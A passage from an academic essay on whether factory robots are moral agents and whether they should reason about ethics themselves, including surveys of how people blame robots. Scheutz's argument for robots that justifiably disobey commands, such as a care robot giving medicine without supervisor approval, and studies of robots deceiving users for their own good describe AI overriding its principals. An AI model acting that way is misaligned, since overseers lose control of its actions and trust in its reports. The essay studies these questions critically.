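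One objection to the argument is that parents and teachers also install values. A defender can reply that upbringing usually works through a child's own growing judgement and leaves her able to reject what she was taught, whereas the surgeons bypassed that judgement. Machine C's training is closer to the surgery, because the robot had no earlier values that could have given it a reason to resist.

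It is less obvious that the argument holds for every possible robot. A robot that spent twenty years revising its goals in response to experience and criticism would have a history more like a child's, even if its first goals came from a factory. Hakli and Mäkelä themselves compare robots with animals, groups and human children in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*. The comparison with children makes it harder to see why a robot's engineered origin should permanently disqualify it from moral agency.

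In their 2019 paper, Hakli and Mäkelä also argue against a compromise some writers have proposed, in which a person and a robot form a hybrid agent and the robot carries part of the responsibility for what they do together. They add that if robots can't be moral agents, they can't be partially responsible either. On this view, even if an accident report attributed 30% of the delay in stopping to a slow controller, it would make no sense to give the controller 30% of the blame.

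### Different questions to ask

Brey wants to keep the standard conception of a moral agent while admitting that artefacts matter morally. He proposes structural ethics, which is the study of whole arrangements of people and things. Anything in the arrangement that helps to determine a moral outcome is a moral factor. Factors can be positive or negative, and intentional or accidental. A speed bump is an intentional positive factor for safe driving, and a pothole that happens to slow cars down is an accidental one.

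In the 2026 accident in Goseong county, workers reportedly restarted a palletising robot while a man was still inside its cell. An analyst using this approach would list the missing locks and warning tags, the restart procedure, what the operator could see from the controls, and the decision to have a forklift driver tidy pallets there, and then ask which of these the company should change. The robot also belongs on the list because of how it moved, although only people can be responsible for the accident.

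The drawback is that almost anything can be a moral factor, even the colour of the man's jacket. The analyst can keep the list manageable by asking how much the outcome would probably have changed if each factor had been different. A lock the man could have fastened before going in would rank near the top.

Brey reserves the term "moral agent" for people partly because of how we deal with them. We can argue with a police officer but not with a speed bump, which we can only move or redesign. Robots that take spoken instructions blur this contrast somewhat, but being able to talk to a machine is different from being able to persuade it. The earlier model, for example, usually did a task even after researchers told it not to. Brey suggests the term "quasi-moral agents" for future machines that can really deliberate about morality but can't bear responsibility.

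In 2020, the philosophers Dorna Behdadi and Christian Munthe proposed dropping much of the argument about what moral agency is and asking instead whether, and how, artificial entities should take part in practices where we normally assume moral agency and responsibility. A company has to decide, for instance, whether a robot should assign shifts or tell a worker that she has made a mistake, even if philosophers never agree about consciousness.

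The older questions about what the robot is like still matter. If a worker wants to appeal against her shifts, for example, it matters whether the robot can understand her reasons. But each practice needs only some of the capacities on the philosophers' lists. An appeal needs somebody who can follow an argument and change the decision, while an apology probably needs somebody who can regret what happened. Considering each practice separately seems more useful than asking for one verdict that covers them all.

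Sedlakova (2026), in *What ethical AI and robots could mean*, also thinks that the debate relies too much on comparisons with people. She worries that describing a system in human terms leads users to expect moral capacities that it only simulates. These terms also change meaning when we apply them to machines, and tests made for people may measure something else in an AI system. She asks, for example, whether an AI can apologise and whether its apology means anything. She proposes starting instead from a specific use and the norms of that setting, then asking whether the system supports or hinders those norms.

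There is some tension here, because Sedlakova also denies that AI is a moral agent on the grounds that it lacks moral understanding, consciousness, responsibility and lived experience, which are all criteria taken from the human case. She can reasonably answer that "moral agent" is a human concept and that we should apply it strictly or not at all, while designers look elsewhere for inspiration. She mentions relations between humans and animals as one model for companionship. A factory could use this model too, since a good working dog signals what it is about to do, and people don't expect it to help make decisions about safety.

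### The three machines under each criterion

The entries below assume an analyst who can inspect the controllers, except where they say otherwise.

| Criterion | Machine A, palletising arm | Machine B, collaborative arm | Machine C, mobile picking robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest of the four ethical grades | Ethical impact agent | Implicit ethical agent | Implicit, if designers built in a threshold for people |
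| Interactive, autonomous and adaptable | Interactive only | Interactive only | Interactive and autonomous; adaptable only to someone who sees the retraining but not the code |
| Free of direct control, apparently intentional, in a responsible role | Only the first | Only the first | The first, and the second to some observers |
| Has an intention to act | No | No | No, unless a score and a threshold are enough |
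| Conscious or sentient | No sign of it | No sign of it | No sign of it |
| Acts for the right reasons | No, its data don't represent people | No, the engineers had the reason | No, though a score for "person" comes closer |
| Has a history compatible with autonomy | No, programmers fixed its rule | No, engineers fixed its limits | No, people chose the examples and the goal |
| Kind of moral factor for workers' safety | Accidental, since the beam is there to find boxes | Intentional, since the stop is there to prevent injury | Intentional in its threshold, accidental in the gaps in its training |
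| Role that people could reasonably give it | Lifting boxes inside a locked cell | Working beside people, with fixed limits | Choosing routes, with a cap on missed people |

### What the answer changes in a factory

For these machines, little depends on which account is correct. Floridi and Sanders are the most willing to call a machine a moral agent, but their definition doesn't require the agent to be responsible. Moor would hold a faulty explicit agent causally responsible and then repair or reprogram it. Even Sullins places most of the blame for less advanced robots on their owners and operators. An analyst can therefore recommend locks, wider limits or a stricter threshold without deciding whether the robot is an agent, and the people who chose the old safeguards must still explain their choices.

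The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* distinguishes writers who reconsider moral agency from those who rethink responsibility itself. This distinction is useful when an accident seems to be nobody's fault. On every account discussed here, calling the robot an agent would give the injured worker nobody new to blame in the ordinary sense. Dividing responsibility among the people involved is a separate problem.

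Whether a robot is a moral agent affects the wording of accident reports. "The robot failed to protect him" can make the machine look partly at fault, so it is better to name the people who could have acted differently.

Whether a robot is a moral agent also affects what workers can expect of it. Sedlakova notes that a robot's physical presence can raise people's expectations of agency, responsiveness and care. A worker who thinks a robot is looking out for her may lean into a spot that its scanner doesn't cover. Before installing a robot with a face or a friendly voice, a company could ask the people who will work beside it what they think it would do if it caught somebody's sleeve. The company could then correct any answer that assumes the robot can do more than its sensors and program allow.

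Ethical competence or moral agency also does not by itself give a robot permission to make decisions for people. Moor points out that a robot might be competent to choose someone's next meal, and she could still reasonably want to choose it herself. A team might feel the same about a robot that shares out work fairly. Whether designers should give a factory robot moral reasoning at all therefore has to be argued separately.

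If a robot came to satisfy the stricter accounts of moral agency, scrapping it might wrong the robot itself, since Sullins thinks that robots that meet his criteria will have rights. Workers could also argue with it about a decision instead of asking an engineer to change a number. An analyst doesn't need to reconsider whether a robot is a moral agent after every software update, but she should if an update lets it revise its own goals, or if tests show that the moral reasons it gives control what it does.

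## Deciding whether the robot should reason about ethics itself

Whether a company should build moral reasoning into a robot is a policy question, separate from whether the robot is a moral agent. Even if a robot met every philosopher's criteria for moral agency, a company could turn it down because a safety fence was cheaper and worked better.

### Four ways to handle a choice

Suppose machine B carries 12-kilogram castings over a bench where a worker clears jams. Sometimes she reaches under a casting while it is in the air. If the arm stops, the load hangs over her hands, and if the arm carries on, the load may hit her elbow. The company has four alternatives:

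- Remove the situation by design. Engineers could put up a fence, route the castings around the bench, or give the arm parts so light that a dropped one would only bruise her.
- Fix the choice at design time. Engineers compare stopping with carrying on, preferably after asking the people who use the bench, and program one response for all such cases.
- Hand the choice to a person. The arm holds still and a light flashes until the worker or her supervisor presses a button to back the load away.
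- Let the robot weigh moral reasons at run time. The controller estimates how each movement would affect her and anyone nearby, takes account of what she has asked for, and selects a response that nobody chose beforehand.

People who argue about whether to build artificial moral agents are mostly arguing about run-time reasoning.

### Scheutz's case for reasoning at run time

In *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures*, Scheutz argues that designers can't foresee every use of a robot, and that almost any everyday decision can turn into one where somebody gets hurt. Robots whose controllers ignore moral considerations will therefore do avoidable harm. He considers a ban on autonomous robots unrealistic, and thinks the only other way to minimise this harm is to give them moral competence.

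In one of his examples, a warehouse robot stops abruptly because a worker has come close, and she runs into it as she tries to dash past. The safety measure has caused the injury, and since the robot doesn't detect that anyone was hurt, it can't learn from the accident.

Scheutz also shows how hard it is to repair a controller by adding rules. Suppose the original rule is "in situation S, do A", and A turns out to be wrong. Engineers can add a list of forbidden actions, so the robot does A only if A isn't on the list. The robot may then do nothing, which could also be wrong, so the engineers put doing nothing on the list and tell the robot to pick the best action that remains. If every action is on the list, the robot has no action left to pick. This could happen with a trapped worker if the engineers had forbidden pressing on him, dragging him and dropping a load on him.

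The robot could fall back on whichever action scores highest in its ordinary calculations, but those may account for time and energy but not injuries. If engineers add moral factors, they still have to decide how to combine them with the others. If saving energy counts for too much, a robot might leave a badly wounded person and wait for help rather than carry him.

Scheutz wants robots to reason more like people do about duties, norms and values, and to justify breaking a rule when they have to. He describes a care robot whose patient wakes up in severe pain and asks for medication. The robot must consult a remote supervisor first, but the connection is down. The medicine would be harmless, and a human carer might well give it to her and explain afterwards. His group found that people accept a robot disobeying a command for the sake of the team's goal if it justifies doing so. A factory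 would have to limit this carefully, because a robot arm should always obey an emergency stop.

The examples support Scheutz's claim that fixed rules go wrong better than they support his remedy. The warehouse robot needed to predict the worker's path and brake gradually, and the care robot needed an exception for lost connections. Scheutz could reply that engineers usually think of such exceptions only after someone has suffered, and that the next gap in the rules will be somewhere else. That seems right, but he sets aside how a robot would recognize a morally charged situation. This is often the hardest part for a factory robot, because its controller can't reason well about a worker's hand if it can't distinguish the hand from a carton.

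### Do safe robots need ethics?

Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins think that nobody has given a good reason for building artificial moral agents. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, they reject seven reasons given by machine ethicists. Poulsen, Byford and colleagues (2019) replied in separate comments in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*, often disagreeing with one another. Formosa and Ryan later answered all seven objections in *Making Moral Machines*.

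One argument is that robots will inevitably need moral reasoning because they will work where people can get hurt. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins answer that being in a morally charged situation is different from having a moral role in it. A therapy dog in a care home could hurt someone, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics. Corti, an AI system, listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack, while a human operator decides what to do. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also object that, on Scheutz's view, all industrial robots should become artificial moral agents, since such robots have killed people. If harm includes leaks of personal data, phones and kettles should become moral agents too, a conclusion they consider untenable.

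The roboticist Alan Winfield, one of the respondents, agrees that explicitly ethical robots aren't inevitable, and noted in 2019 that only a few laboratory prototypes existed. The machine ethicists Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson consider the need for machine ethics inevitable, because autonomous machines whose actions matter morally are already on the way. The philosopher Fabio Fossa argues that if a job calls for moral judgement when a person does it, automating the whole job gives the machine a moral role. Corti doesn't contradict this, because it only supports the operator. Formosa and Ryan take the middle position that some machines need moral reasoning, though a toaster doesn't.

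Fossa's point applies to a robot that takes over a supervisor's job of sharing out work. Somebody still has to supply the judgement the supervisor used to provide, but this could be an engineer who writes the rule or a manager who checks the rota each morning. Automating the job therefore doesn't by itself require the robot to reason about ethics at run time.

Preventing harm is the reason for giving robots ethical reasoning that is closest to Scheutz's argument. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins respond that people have always dealt with dangerous machines by adding safety features or limiting where they use them. Lifts have door sensors, lawnmowers have blade guards, and people keep chainsaws out of nurseries. They argue that calling a robot moral because it avoids injuring people reduces ethics to safety and leaves out rights, freedoms and competing ideas of a good life. Calling it moral may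 also lead people to believe that it cares about them.

Some respondents accept much of this. The philosopher Alejandro Rosas agrees that a machine with a limited job and a manageable set of rules, such as a cash machine, can do the right thing without moral reasoning. Fossa agrees that ethics is more than safety but thinks this is why safe robots aren't enough. He imagines a very weak patient of sound mind who decides to stop eating. Her robot keeps feeding her without physically hurting her, so it is safe, but it arguably wrongs her.

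Poulsen would combine the two approaches and always give priority to safe design. His example is an autonomous wheelchair that lets an impatient user take over the steering and speed, but locks the user out of the controls when the wheelchair is about to hit something.

Under Formosa and Ryan's more general test, a robot may need moral reasoning if doing nothing would allow harm, if it has to weigh one person's safety against another's, or if safety conflicts with another value, such as a patient's right to refuse medicine. Leaving the judgement to a human must also be impossible, too slow or otherwise inappropriate. This last condition rules out many of the factory functions discussed earlier, because a manager can approve a rota the evening before and decide in advance what the robot may record.

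Even a case that passes the test might need only a fixed rule. Formosa and Ryan would consider a car a simple artificial moral agent if it swerved towards the lane with fewer pedestrians to maximise happiness. Its programmers chose that principle when they designed it, so the car only has to count the pedestrians. Some of the disagreement with van Wynsberghe and Robbins may therefore be about how much a machine has to work out before we call what it does moral reasoning.

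### Complexity, trust and misuse

Another argument for moral reasoning is that complex robots will do things their designers can't predict. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would instead restrict where such robots work. AlphaGo's moves surprised its designers, but it could do no harm because it only played Go. Robbins later called this approach "envelopment". A dishwasher, for example, washes inside a box, so it can't hit anyone as a humanoid robot at a sink might.

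Formosa and Ryan reply that confining self-driving cars to special zones would sacrifice many of their benefits, and that a person or animal could still get in. A factory cell is already such a zone, so envelopment suits industrial robots unusually well and sacrifices less than it would on public roads. Their worry about people getting in still applies, since many of the accidents described earlier happened to someone inside the cell for maintenance. Winfield doesn't accept that complexity is a special reason to give a robot moral reasoning, because the real world makes every robot somewhat unpredictable.

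Machine ethicists also hope that moral reasoning will increase public trust in robots. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins ask whether people are supposed to trust the algorithm, its designers or the development process. Trusting the algorithm requires opening it to scrutiny, while trusting the designers or the process requires codes of conduct and standards. They also think it is inconsistent to describe robots as unpredictable and then expect people to trust them.

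The Andersons want the robot to follow an explicit ethical principle that it could cite to justify its behaviour. Erica Neely, another respondent, points out that we trust people who are neither transparent nor perfectly consistent. Formosa and Ryan think moral reasoning could increase trust, but could also reduce it, since a robot that weighs reasons may be harder to predict and might even deceive a patient for her own good.

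Winfield doubts that ethical behaviour would lead to trust and says only field trials could settle the question. He suggests letting an elderly person ask her care robot what it would do if she fell, so she can learn whether it behaves as she expects. Machine B could pass a similar test without any moral reasoning, because it always stops when someone is inside the inner limit.

A robot with moral reasoning might also refuse to take part in wrongdoing. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins object that misuse is often hard to identify. They describe a car that won't start for a driver who has been drinking, even though she is trying to escape a violent partner. Formosa and Ryan answer that an ordinary breathalyser can't consider her danger, so they don't see why it would be better than a car that tries to. Poulsen disagrees and would never put moral reasoning into a breathalyser, because its main job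 is safety. Neely considers misuse a bad reason for building artificial moral agents, since people can misuse almost anything.

Giving a robot moral reasoning can create an opportunity for misuse. Winfield and a colleague turned an ethical robot into an aggressive one by changing less than one line of its code. In a factory, a switch that cuts the power when someone opens a guard prevents one obvious kind of misuse without requiring the robot to judge anyone's motives.

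### Better decisions and better ethics

Some writers expect robots to become better moral reasoners than people because robots would be impartial and never get tired. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins object that "better" assumes a standard of moral truth that we may not have. Emotions may also be necessary for moral judgement, and people who leave moral decisions to robots could lose the skill of making them.

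On the missing standard, Rosas replies that we already agree on enough, including human rights, to judge what machines do. The Andersons propose that machines shouldn't act autonomously where there is no consensus about the right behaviour. Formosa and Ryan add that a driver in an emergency has time only for instinct, while a car might have time to compare the options. The car could then do better than the driver even if no one has settled the nature of moral truth. Winfield is less optimistic, and says his experiments showed that it is a fallacy to think robots can resolve dilemmas better than humans.

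Poulsen compares the worry about losing skills to Socrates' claim that writing would make people forgetful, which Poulsen says nobody has shown to be true. The worry seems more realistic in a factory, where a supervisor who has never had to divide up the heavy work may do it badly when the system fails.

Finally, building moral machines might help us understand morality. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins respond that ethical theories have little to do with how people actually reason, which depends on emotion, circumstances and our evolutionary past. The Andersons, however, claim that machine learning helped them extract from experts' judgements a principle of medical ethics that nobody had stated before. Even if they are right, this is a reason to build such machines in a laboratory, and it doesn't show that a factory should buy one. Winfield holds roughly this view. He values the research but doubts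 that it is wise to use the robots in the real world. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins propose a moratorium only on commercial robots and would let academics continue to study the issues, so they and Winfield agree more than their papers suggest.

### How scholars divide

Martinho, Poulsen and colleagues (2021), in *Perspectives about artificial moral agents*, studied these disagreements using Q-methodology, in which participants rank statements against one another and researchers group people with similar rankings. They collected 203 statements from academic and popular writing and reduced them to 45. They invited 277 scholars who had published on AI ethics, and 50 completed the survey. Each respondent placed the statements on a scale from −5 (disagree) to +5 (agree). The researchers identified five perspectives.

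| Perspective | Rankings that defined it | Main view |
|---|---|---|
| Machine ethics as the way forward | 13 | Moral machines are unavoidable and will help us understand morality |
| Verification is sufficient | 9 | Machines should be transparent, accountable and predictable, and progress doesn't require artificial morality |
| Human values with moral uncertainty | 8 | External safeguards aren't enough, and a machine committed to the wrong principles could be dangerous |
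| Machines cannot moralise | 9 | Machines lack the understanding and free will that moral agency requires |
| Machines as superior moral agents | 3 | Logical machines would prevent harm and reason better than people |

The numbers show how far apart the perspectives are, but not how common each one is, because the method is designed only to find perspectives. For example, the statement that technological progress requires artificial morality scored 4 in the first row's perspective and −4 in the second row's, according to the supplement to *Perspectives about Artificial Moral Agents* (2021).

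Scheutz's argument gets mixed support from the 2020 survey of scholars. Only one perspective, defined by three rankings, included strong agreement that developing artificial moral agents prevents machines from hurting people. The scholars who favoured moral uncertainty agreed with Scheutz that safety features and restricted settings can't guarantee safety. However, both the supporters of verification and those who think machines can't moralise gave the top score to a statement that machines won't soon replace human judgement in difficult, surprising or ambiguous moral situations, which are the situations for which Scheutz wants moral reasoning. Some of these scholars may have changed their minds since language models improved.

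### Releasing a trapped worker

An arm that has pinned a man against a conveyor seems to pass Formosa and Ryan's test. Doing nothing allows further harm, and help may come too late, as in the 1979 American accident where nobody found the victim for half an hour.

But predicting which movement will free him with the least further injury is usually harder than weighing values. Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky made a similar point about Winfield's simulated robot, which couldn't save everyone from falling into a hole. They argued that it would help to make the robot more capable, but not to make it more ethical.

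Engineers could fix a response in advance, such as cutting the force and then moving the arm a few centimetres back along its path. That space was empty a moment earlier, so the arm is less likely to hit anything new. Moving back would still be wrong if the gripper was holding the man's sleeve.

Whether the robot should wait for a person depends on how quickly she can answer. Suppose, for illustration, that the fixed release gives the man a 90% chance of survival. An operator watching through a camera could give him a 98% chance if she acted at once, but each minute of delay would lower it by 2 percentage points. Waiting for her is then better only if she acts in less than four minutes. A designer could have the arm call her and start the fixed release if nobody answers within 20 seconds. This would also cover a lost connection like the one in Scheutz's care example. A robot that reasoned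 for itself would have to achieve better results than this arrangement to be worth using.

The man may be the best person to ask, since he can feel which way the arm is pressing. He could direct the arm with a few spoken commands, while a fixed limit prevents it from pressing harder, much as Poulsen's wheelchair limits its user. Engineers would still need another plan in case he was unconscious.

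If the robot can free a trapped man only with a movement that would hit a rescuer, the Andersons' rule about consensus seems to favour holding still, but that could kill the trapped man. It makes more sense to apply their rule before the robot goes into service and change any layout that could force such a choice. If engineers can't change the layout, they and the workers can at least discuss the priorities beforehand, which an operator can't do in a few seconds.

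### When each alternative is better

Removing an ethical decision situation is best when the robot can still do its job. If engineers leave enough space between the arm and the conveyor, the arm can't crush anyone there even if the sensors fail and the operator is away. A fence works less well if people constantly have to reach in for their work, because they will probably find a way round it.

Fixing the robot's choice in advance suits cases where people can list the situations beforehand and would agree, after discussion, on what the robot should do. It is also preferable when the robot must respond within a fraction of a second or when people nearby need to know exactly what the arm will do.

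A person should decide when values conflict and a delay would do little harm, for instance when a rota would give heavy castings to someone who has just returned from an injury. The person deciding needs to see the relevant facts and have the authority to refuse. If requests come too fast for that person to consider them, the company should choose one of the alternatives.

Run-time moral reasoning is the better choice only if the situations are too varied to list, a person would be too slow or unavailable, and the robot's data represent what matters morally. Tests should also show that the robot does better than the best fixed rule. Machines A and B don't need run-time reasoning, and machine C would first have to detect people reliably. Even a robot that met all these conditions should have fixed limits that override its reasoning, as Poulsen proposes. For most movements the limit can be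 a protective stop, but releasing a trapped worker would require a different limit, such as a maximum force.

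## Writing the situation as a scenario and asking people to judge it

A robot's limits, fallback actions and fairness rules depend on value judgments, which need not come only from engineers. A company can describe a situation in a few sentences, ask other people what should happen, and change one detail at a time to see which ones affect their answers. Psychologists call these descriptions vignettes. Many are versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one.

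### Turning a function into a scenario

The scenario should make clear who chooses, what the chooser knows, what the options are and how likely each outcome is. An example is machine B carrying a casting over a bench while a worker reaches underneath.

"The robot stopped" could mean that the controller applied an engineer's rule, that it worked out a response for itself or that an operator pressed a button, and readers may judge these cases differently. Readers also know that a woman is reaching under the casting, while machine B measures only the distance to the nearest object. Writing that the robot "sees her hand" wrongly implies that it can recognize a hand.

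The options should include every action the controller could still carry out, even dull ones such as slowing down. The writer should also give probabilities. If the writer says only that the casting "might" fall, one reader may imagine a 1% chance and another 50%, and they could disagree about the right action despite sharing the same values.

To learn whether a detail affects people's judgments, researchers write versions of the scenario that differ only in that detail. They can show each person one version or several. Showing several requires fewer people, but the order should be random because answering one question can affect how someone answers the next.

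### People choosing beside a robot

Eich, Klichowicz and Bocklisch (2023), in *How automation level influences moral decisions of humans collaborating with industrial robots*, gave eight dilemmas to 222 people in an online survey. They used four levels of collaboration:

- Level 1: the person and the robot do separate tasks in separate areas.
- Level 2: they share a task, and the robot holds parts in a common zone without touching the person.
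- Level 3: they hand parts to each other.
- Level 4: they handle the same part together, with the robot holding it while the person moves it into place.

Each level had one dilemma about death and one about injury. In the level 1 dilemma about death, a robot malfunctions and heads for five of your colleagues at a life-threatening speed. You are too light to stop it, but you could push a bulkier colleague into its path, almost certainly killing them. Participants answered on a four-point scale from yes to no, and the researchers converted the answers so that 1 was the most deontological and 4 the most utilitarian.

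People's answers were more utilitarian about injury than about death, and became more utilitarian as the collaboration got closer. Partial eta squared, roughly the share of the variation in answers that a factor accounts for once the other factors are set aside, was 0.41 for the type of dilemma and 0.23 for the level of collaboration. All the levels differed except 2 and 3. Eich and colleagues suggest that people may adapt to the robot's rationality, or rely too much on the robot and shift responsibility onto it, but the experiment didn't test either explanation.

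The effect of the level also depended on the type of dilemma. At level 3, for example, answers were deontological about death but fairly utilitarian about injury. The paper prints an effect size of 0.95 for this interaction, which would be enormous. We can check it from the reported test statistic *F* = 23.26, with 1 and 221 degrees of freedom:

23.26/(23.26 + 221) ≈ 0.095

The decimal point is probably misplaced, since the same formula reproduces the other two effect sizes. The first degrees-of-freedom value is also odd, because it is one, and a comparison of four levels normally has three. The printed tests may be for a straight-line trend. Anyone who needs the exact effect sizes should reanalyse the data, which the researchers offer to share.

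The design causes more serious problems. The human chooses in every dilemma, so the results are about how people might act beside a robot rather than what a robot should do. In the level 1 story, a runaway trolley could replace the robot without changing the dilemma.

Each combination of level and type also had only one dilemma, so the levels differed in more than closeness. In the dilemmas about death, the robot moved erratically at levels 1 and 3, while at levels 2 and 4 the danger came from the heavy parts it was holding or lowering. Eich and colleagues acknowledge that people may reason differently about a fault they can understand.

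Everyone also saw the levels in rising order, so by level 4 they had already considered several sacrifices and may have got used to the idea. The researchers doubt that order mattered much, citing evidence that people's moral judgements are very consistent. But in their own data, only five of the 28 possible pairs of dilemmas showed a significant correlation, so a person's answer to one dilemma was often a poor predictor of their answer to another.

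The participants were mainly students, with an average age of 26, and three quarters were women. An experienced operator might doubt that a human body would stop the robot, or ask why nobody could press the emergency stop.

The study still deserves some credit for using a workplace and for including injuries as well as deaths. A follow-up could use several stories per level, keep the fault the same, randomise the order and recruit people who work with robots. Until then, it is reasonable to treat the effect of closeness as a hypothesis.

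### When the robot chooses

*Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2015) compared people's judgments of a human and a robot in two online experiments with 316 participants in total. In the story, a repairman or an advanced repair robot in a coal mine sees a runaway train carrying four miners. Switching the train to a side track would save them but kill another miner. Participants expected the robot to make the sacrifice more than they expected the human to, and they blamed the robot more for refusing.

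The finding about blame has held up better than the one about expectations. In *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021) reanalysed answers from 127 people in the original research. They found that 73.5% considered it permissible for the robot to switch the train and 65.4% considered it permissible for the human, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also mention unpublished replications that found no difference.

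The final analysis of their own larger experiment included 712 Japanese and 422 American participants. The experiment used a more graphic case, in which the agent can save four miners by opening a chute through which another miner will fall to his death. Participants first judged whether opening the chute was permissible, then learned what the agent did and rated how much blame the agent deserved.

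| Judgement | Robot | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Japan: opening the chute is permissible | 50.6% | 39.7% |
| United States: opening the chute is permissible | 54.8% | 56.8% |
| Both countries: average blame for opening it | 42.4 | 41.2 |
| Both countries: average blame for leaving it shut | 23.7 | 14.3 |

The Japanese participants were more willing to let a robot than a human open the chute, while the Americans made no clear distinction. Both groups tended to blame the robot more than the human for leaving the chute shut, although the difference wasn't significant among the Americans alone.

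People blamed the robot far more for opening the chute, which sacrificed one person for four, than for leaving it shut. A company that only wanted to avoid blame would therefore have the robot do nothing. People did blame the robot more than the human for leaving the chute shut, but that doesn't show they want robots to make the sacrifice.

In *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, Malle and Scheutz found that people blamed robots more for inaction than for action. According to *An Explorative Comparison of Blame Attributions*, this happened when pictures showed a mechanical-looking robot, but people judged a humanoid robot more as they judged a human. Illustrating a questionnaire with a more humanlike robot could therefore change the result.

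The averages also leave out many of the people who might object to the exercise. In the chute experiment, of the participants who read about a robot, 18.7% of the Japanese and 25.1% of the Americans either rejected it as a target of moral judgement or shifted the blame to its designers, and the researchers excluded them from the comparison. Excluding them makes sense for studying how people blame robots, but a company deciding whether to give a robot such choices should probably count these answers as objections.

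Findings from other studies differ on whether people judge machines more harshly than they judge humans. In *Should Moral Decisions be Different for Human and Artificial Cognitive Agents?*, Hristova and Grinberg found that people blamed a humanoid robot less than a human or an automated system. PsyPost's *New scientific findings highlight the complexity of moral judgments of AI agents* describes research by Yuyan Zhang and colleagues, whose participants considered an AI's action in the trolley problem less permissible and more blameworthy than a human's. In *AI in the Sky*, Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz found that people applied the same norms to humans and AI in a military dilemma but blamed them to different degrees. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* reviews earlier work and describes the evidence as mixed and strongly dependent on context, which seems right.

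### Calling a machine autonomous

People can blame a machine even when it faces no dilemma. Dawtry and Callan wrote 24 short accident reports for *Hazardous machinery* (2023) and varied only whether they called the equipment an "autonomous robot" or a "machine". In one, a worker is repairing a conveyor at a car plant when a metal rod that the equipment is moving goes through his shoulder. On a seven-point scale, 145 participants blamed the autonomous robots about 0.3 points more on average than the machines. They blamed the safety manager almost equally in both versions.

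In another experiment, 282 people read about a military robot that had killed a girl. They blamed the robot more when the description made it sound more sophisticated, with an average rating of 3.53 out of 7, compared with 2.95 when it sounded less so. Blame for the commanding officer stayed at about 5 either way.

So people seem to have blamed the robot in addition to the humans. But the World Economic Forum's *We blame robots for work accidents when they're autonomous* (2019) describes an experiment in which participants usually blamed the robot instead of the worker when they learned that the robot was autonomous and the worker was only monitoring it. When they learned that the worker was operating the robot, they usually blamed the worker.

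These results are compatible because the worker's job changed from operating to monitoring, while Dawtry and Callan's safety manager always had the same duty. *Distributing Blame Among Multiple Entities When Autonomous Technologies Cause Harm* (McManus, Mesick and Rutchick) also found that as a human driver or soldier became less involved, people blamed them less and others more. *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham) found that people blamed whichever agent, human or machine, had violated a norm, and that the more they blamed one agent, the less they blamed the other.

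A scenario about machine B should therefore state each person's job and whether they did it properly, and describe the controller without calling it "autonomous" or "intelligent". If it uses those words, participants may assign some of the blame in reaction to them. Participants' answers don't establish who is actually responsible.

### Lay people and ethicists

Researchers can also ask people with training in ethics. *Toward Ethical Robotic Behavior in Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (Chen, Surendran and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 100 lay people and 22 ethics experts about deception in two tasks. One was helping an older adult practise sorting pills, where a mistake could be fatal. The other was playing the board game Connect Four with a child, who might enjoy being allowed to win.

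The lay people gave their own opinions. The experts answered according to five ethical frameworks: utilitarianism, Kantian ethics (a duty-based theory), social justice theory, virtue ethics and the ethics of care, which emphasises relationships and the needs of people who depend on us. Chen and colleagues then tested whether deception was more acceptable in one task than in the other.

When the adult was frustrated after a single mistake, or the child after a single loss, only the ethics of care showed a significant difference between the two cases, with deception more acceptable in the game. When the adult had got half the pills wrong or the child had lost five games in a row, deceiving the adult was significantly less acceptable than deceiving the child, both in the lay answers and under every framework except social justice theory.

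The contrast between frameworks is fragile. For small samples, the researchers used an exact test. If *n* experts gave different answers for the two tasks and all differed in the same direction, the *p*-value is:

2 × (1/2)ⁿ

Six such experts give a p-value of 0.031, the value reported for the ethics of care after a single mistake, and five give 0.0625, the value reported for Kantian ethics after a single mistake. One expert may therefore have made the difference between a significant and a non-significant result. Unlike the lay people, the experts could also answer "uncertain". The analysis dropped those answers, which made up 22% of expert answers about the pills and 38% about the game.

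Chen and colleagues think people were stricter about the pills because the risk was greater. That is plausible, but the tasks also differed in the person's age and in the kind of deception. A factory version could separate the effect of risk from these other differences. Suppose a robot is training a frustrated new worker who has assembled half his parts wrongly, and it could tell him he is doing well. He could be assembling car brakes in one version and cardboard display stands in another, with everything else the same.

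Asking experts to apply a framework they may not believe in helps identify where the theories disagree. It doesn't establish which theory is right, and a robot would still need a way to choose between them.

### Should the robot do what most people say?

Suppose a good survey finds that 55% of people would have the robot open the chute. One argument for following the majority comes from the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. If each person is slightly more likely to be right than wrong, and they judge independently, the majority of a large group is very likely to be right. With 221 people who each have a 55% chance of being right, the majority is right about 93% of the time.

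But if each person has a 45% chance of being right, then by the same calculation the majority is right only about 7% of the time. We don't know whether people are better than chance at such questions. They also don't judge independently, since they all read the same story and may share a prejudice or be misled by the same word.

A majority can also favour an arrangement because someone else bears the burden. If nine permanent employees and an agency worker voted on a robot's route, the route closest to the agency worker's bench might win nine to one. He could still fairly complain that the others had put him at risk to protect themselves. A company should therefore separately examine the answers of the people most exposed to the danger, and take their objections seriously even when there are few.

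Some people don't want robots to make moral judgements at all. In *Human preferences for cognitive and emotional capabilities in robots*, Nääs, Thellman and Ziemke (2025) asked 271 people in Sweden which mental abilities they wanted in one of six kinds of robot, none of them industrial. Of the 84 people who added usable comments, 16 raised concerns about morality, such as whose morality the robot would follow. One wrote that "individuals" who can't be held accountable shouldn't make moral decisions. Respondents couldn't express that view in a questionnaire that offered only "open the chute" and "leave it shut".

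Surveys are still useful because they can reveal a consideration that the engineers forgot, or show that workers will find a planned behaviour shocking. If most operators object to a fallback action, the engineers should find out why before using it. They may discover a good reason to change it, or a misunderstanding that training could correct. The decision should depend on how good the operators' reasons are as well as on how many people share them.

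### Are sacrificial dilemmas the wrong cases?

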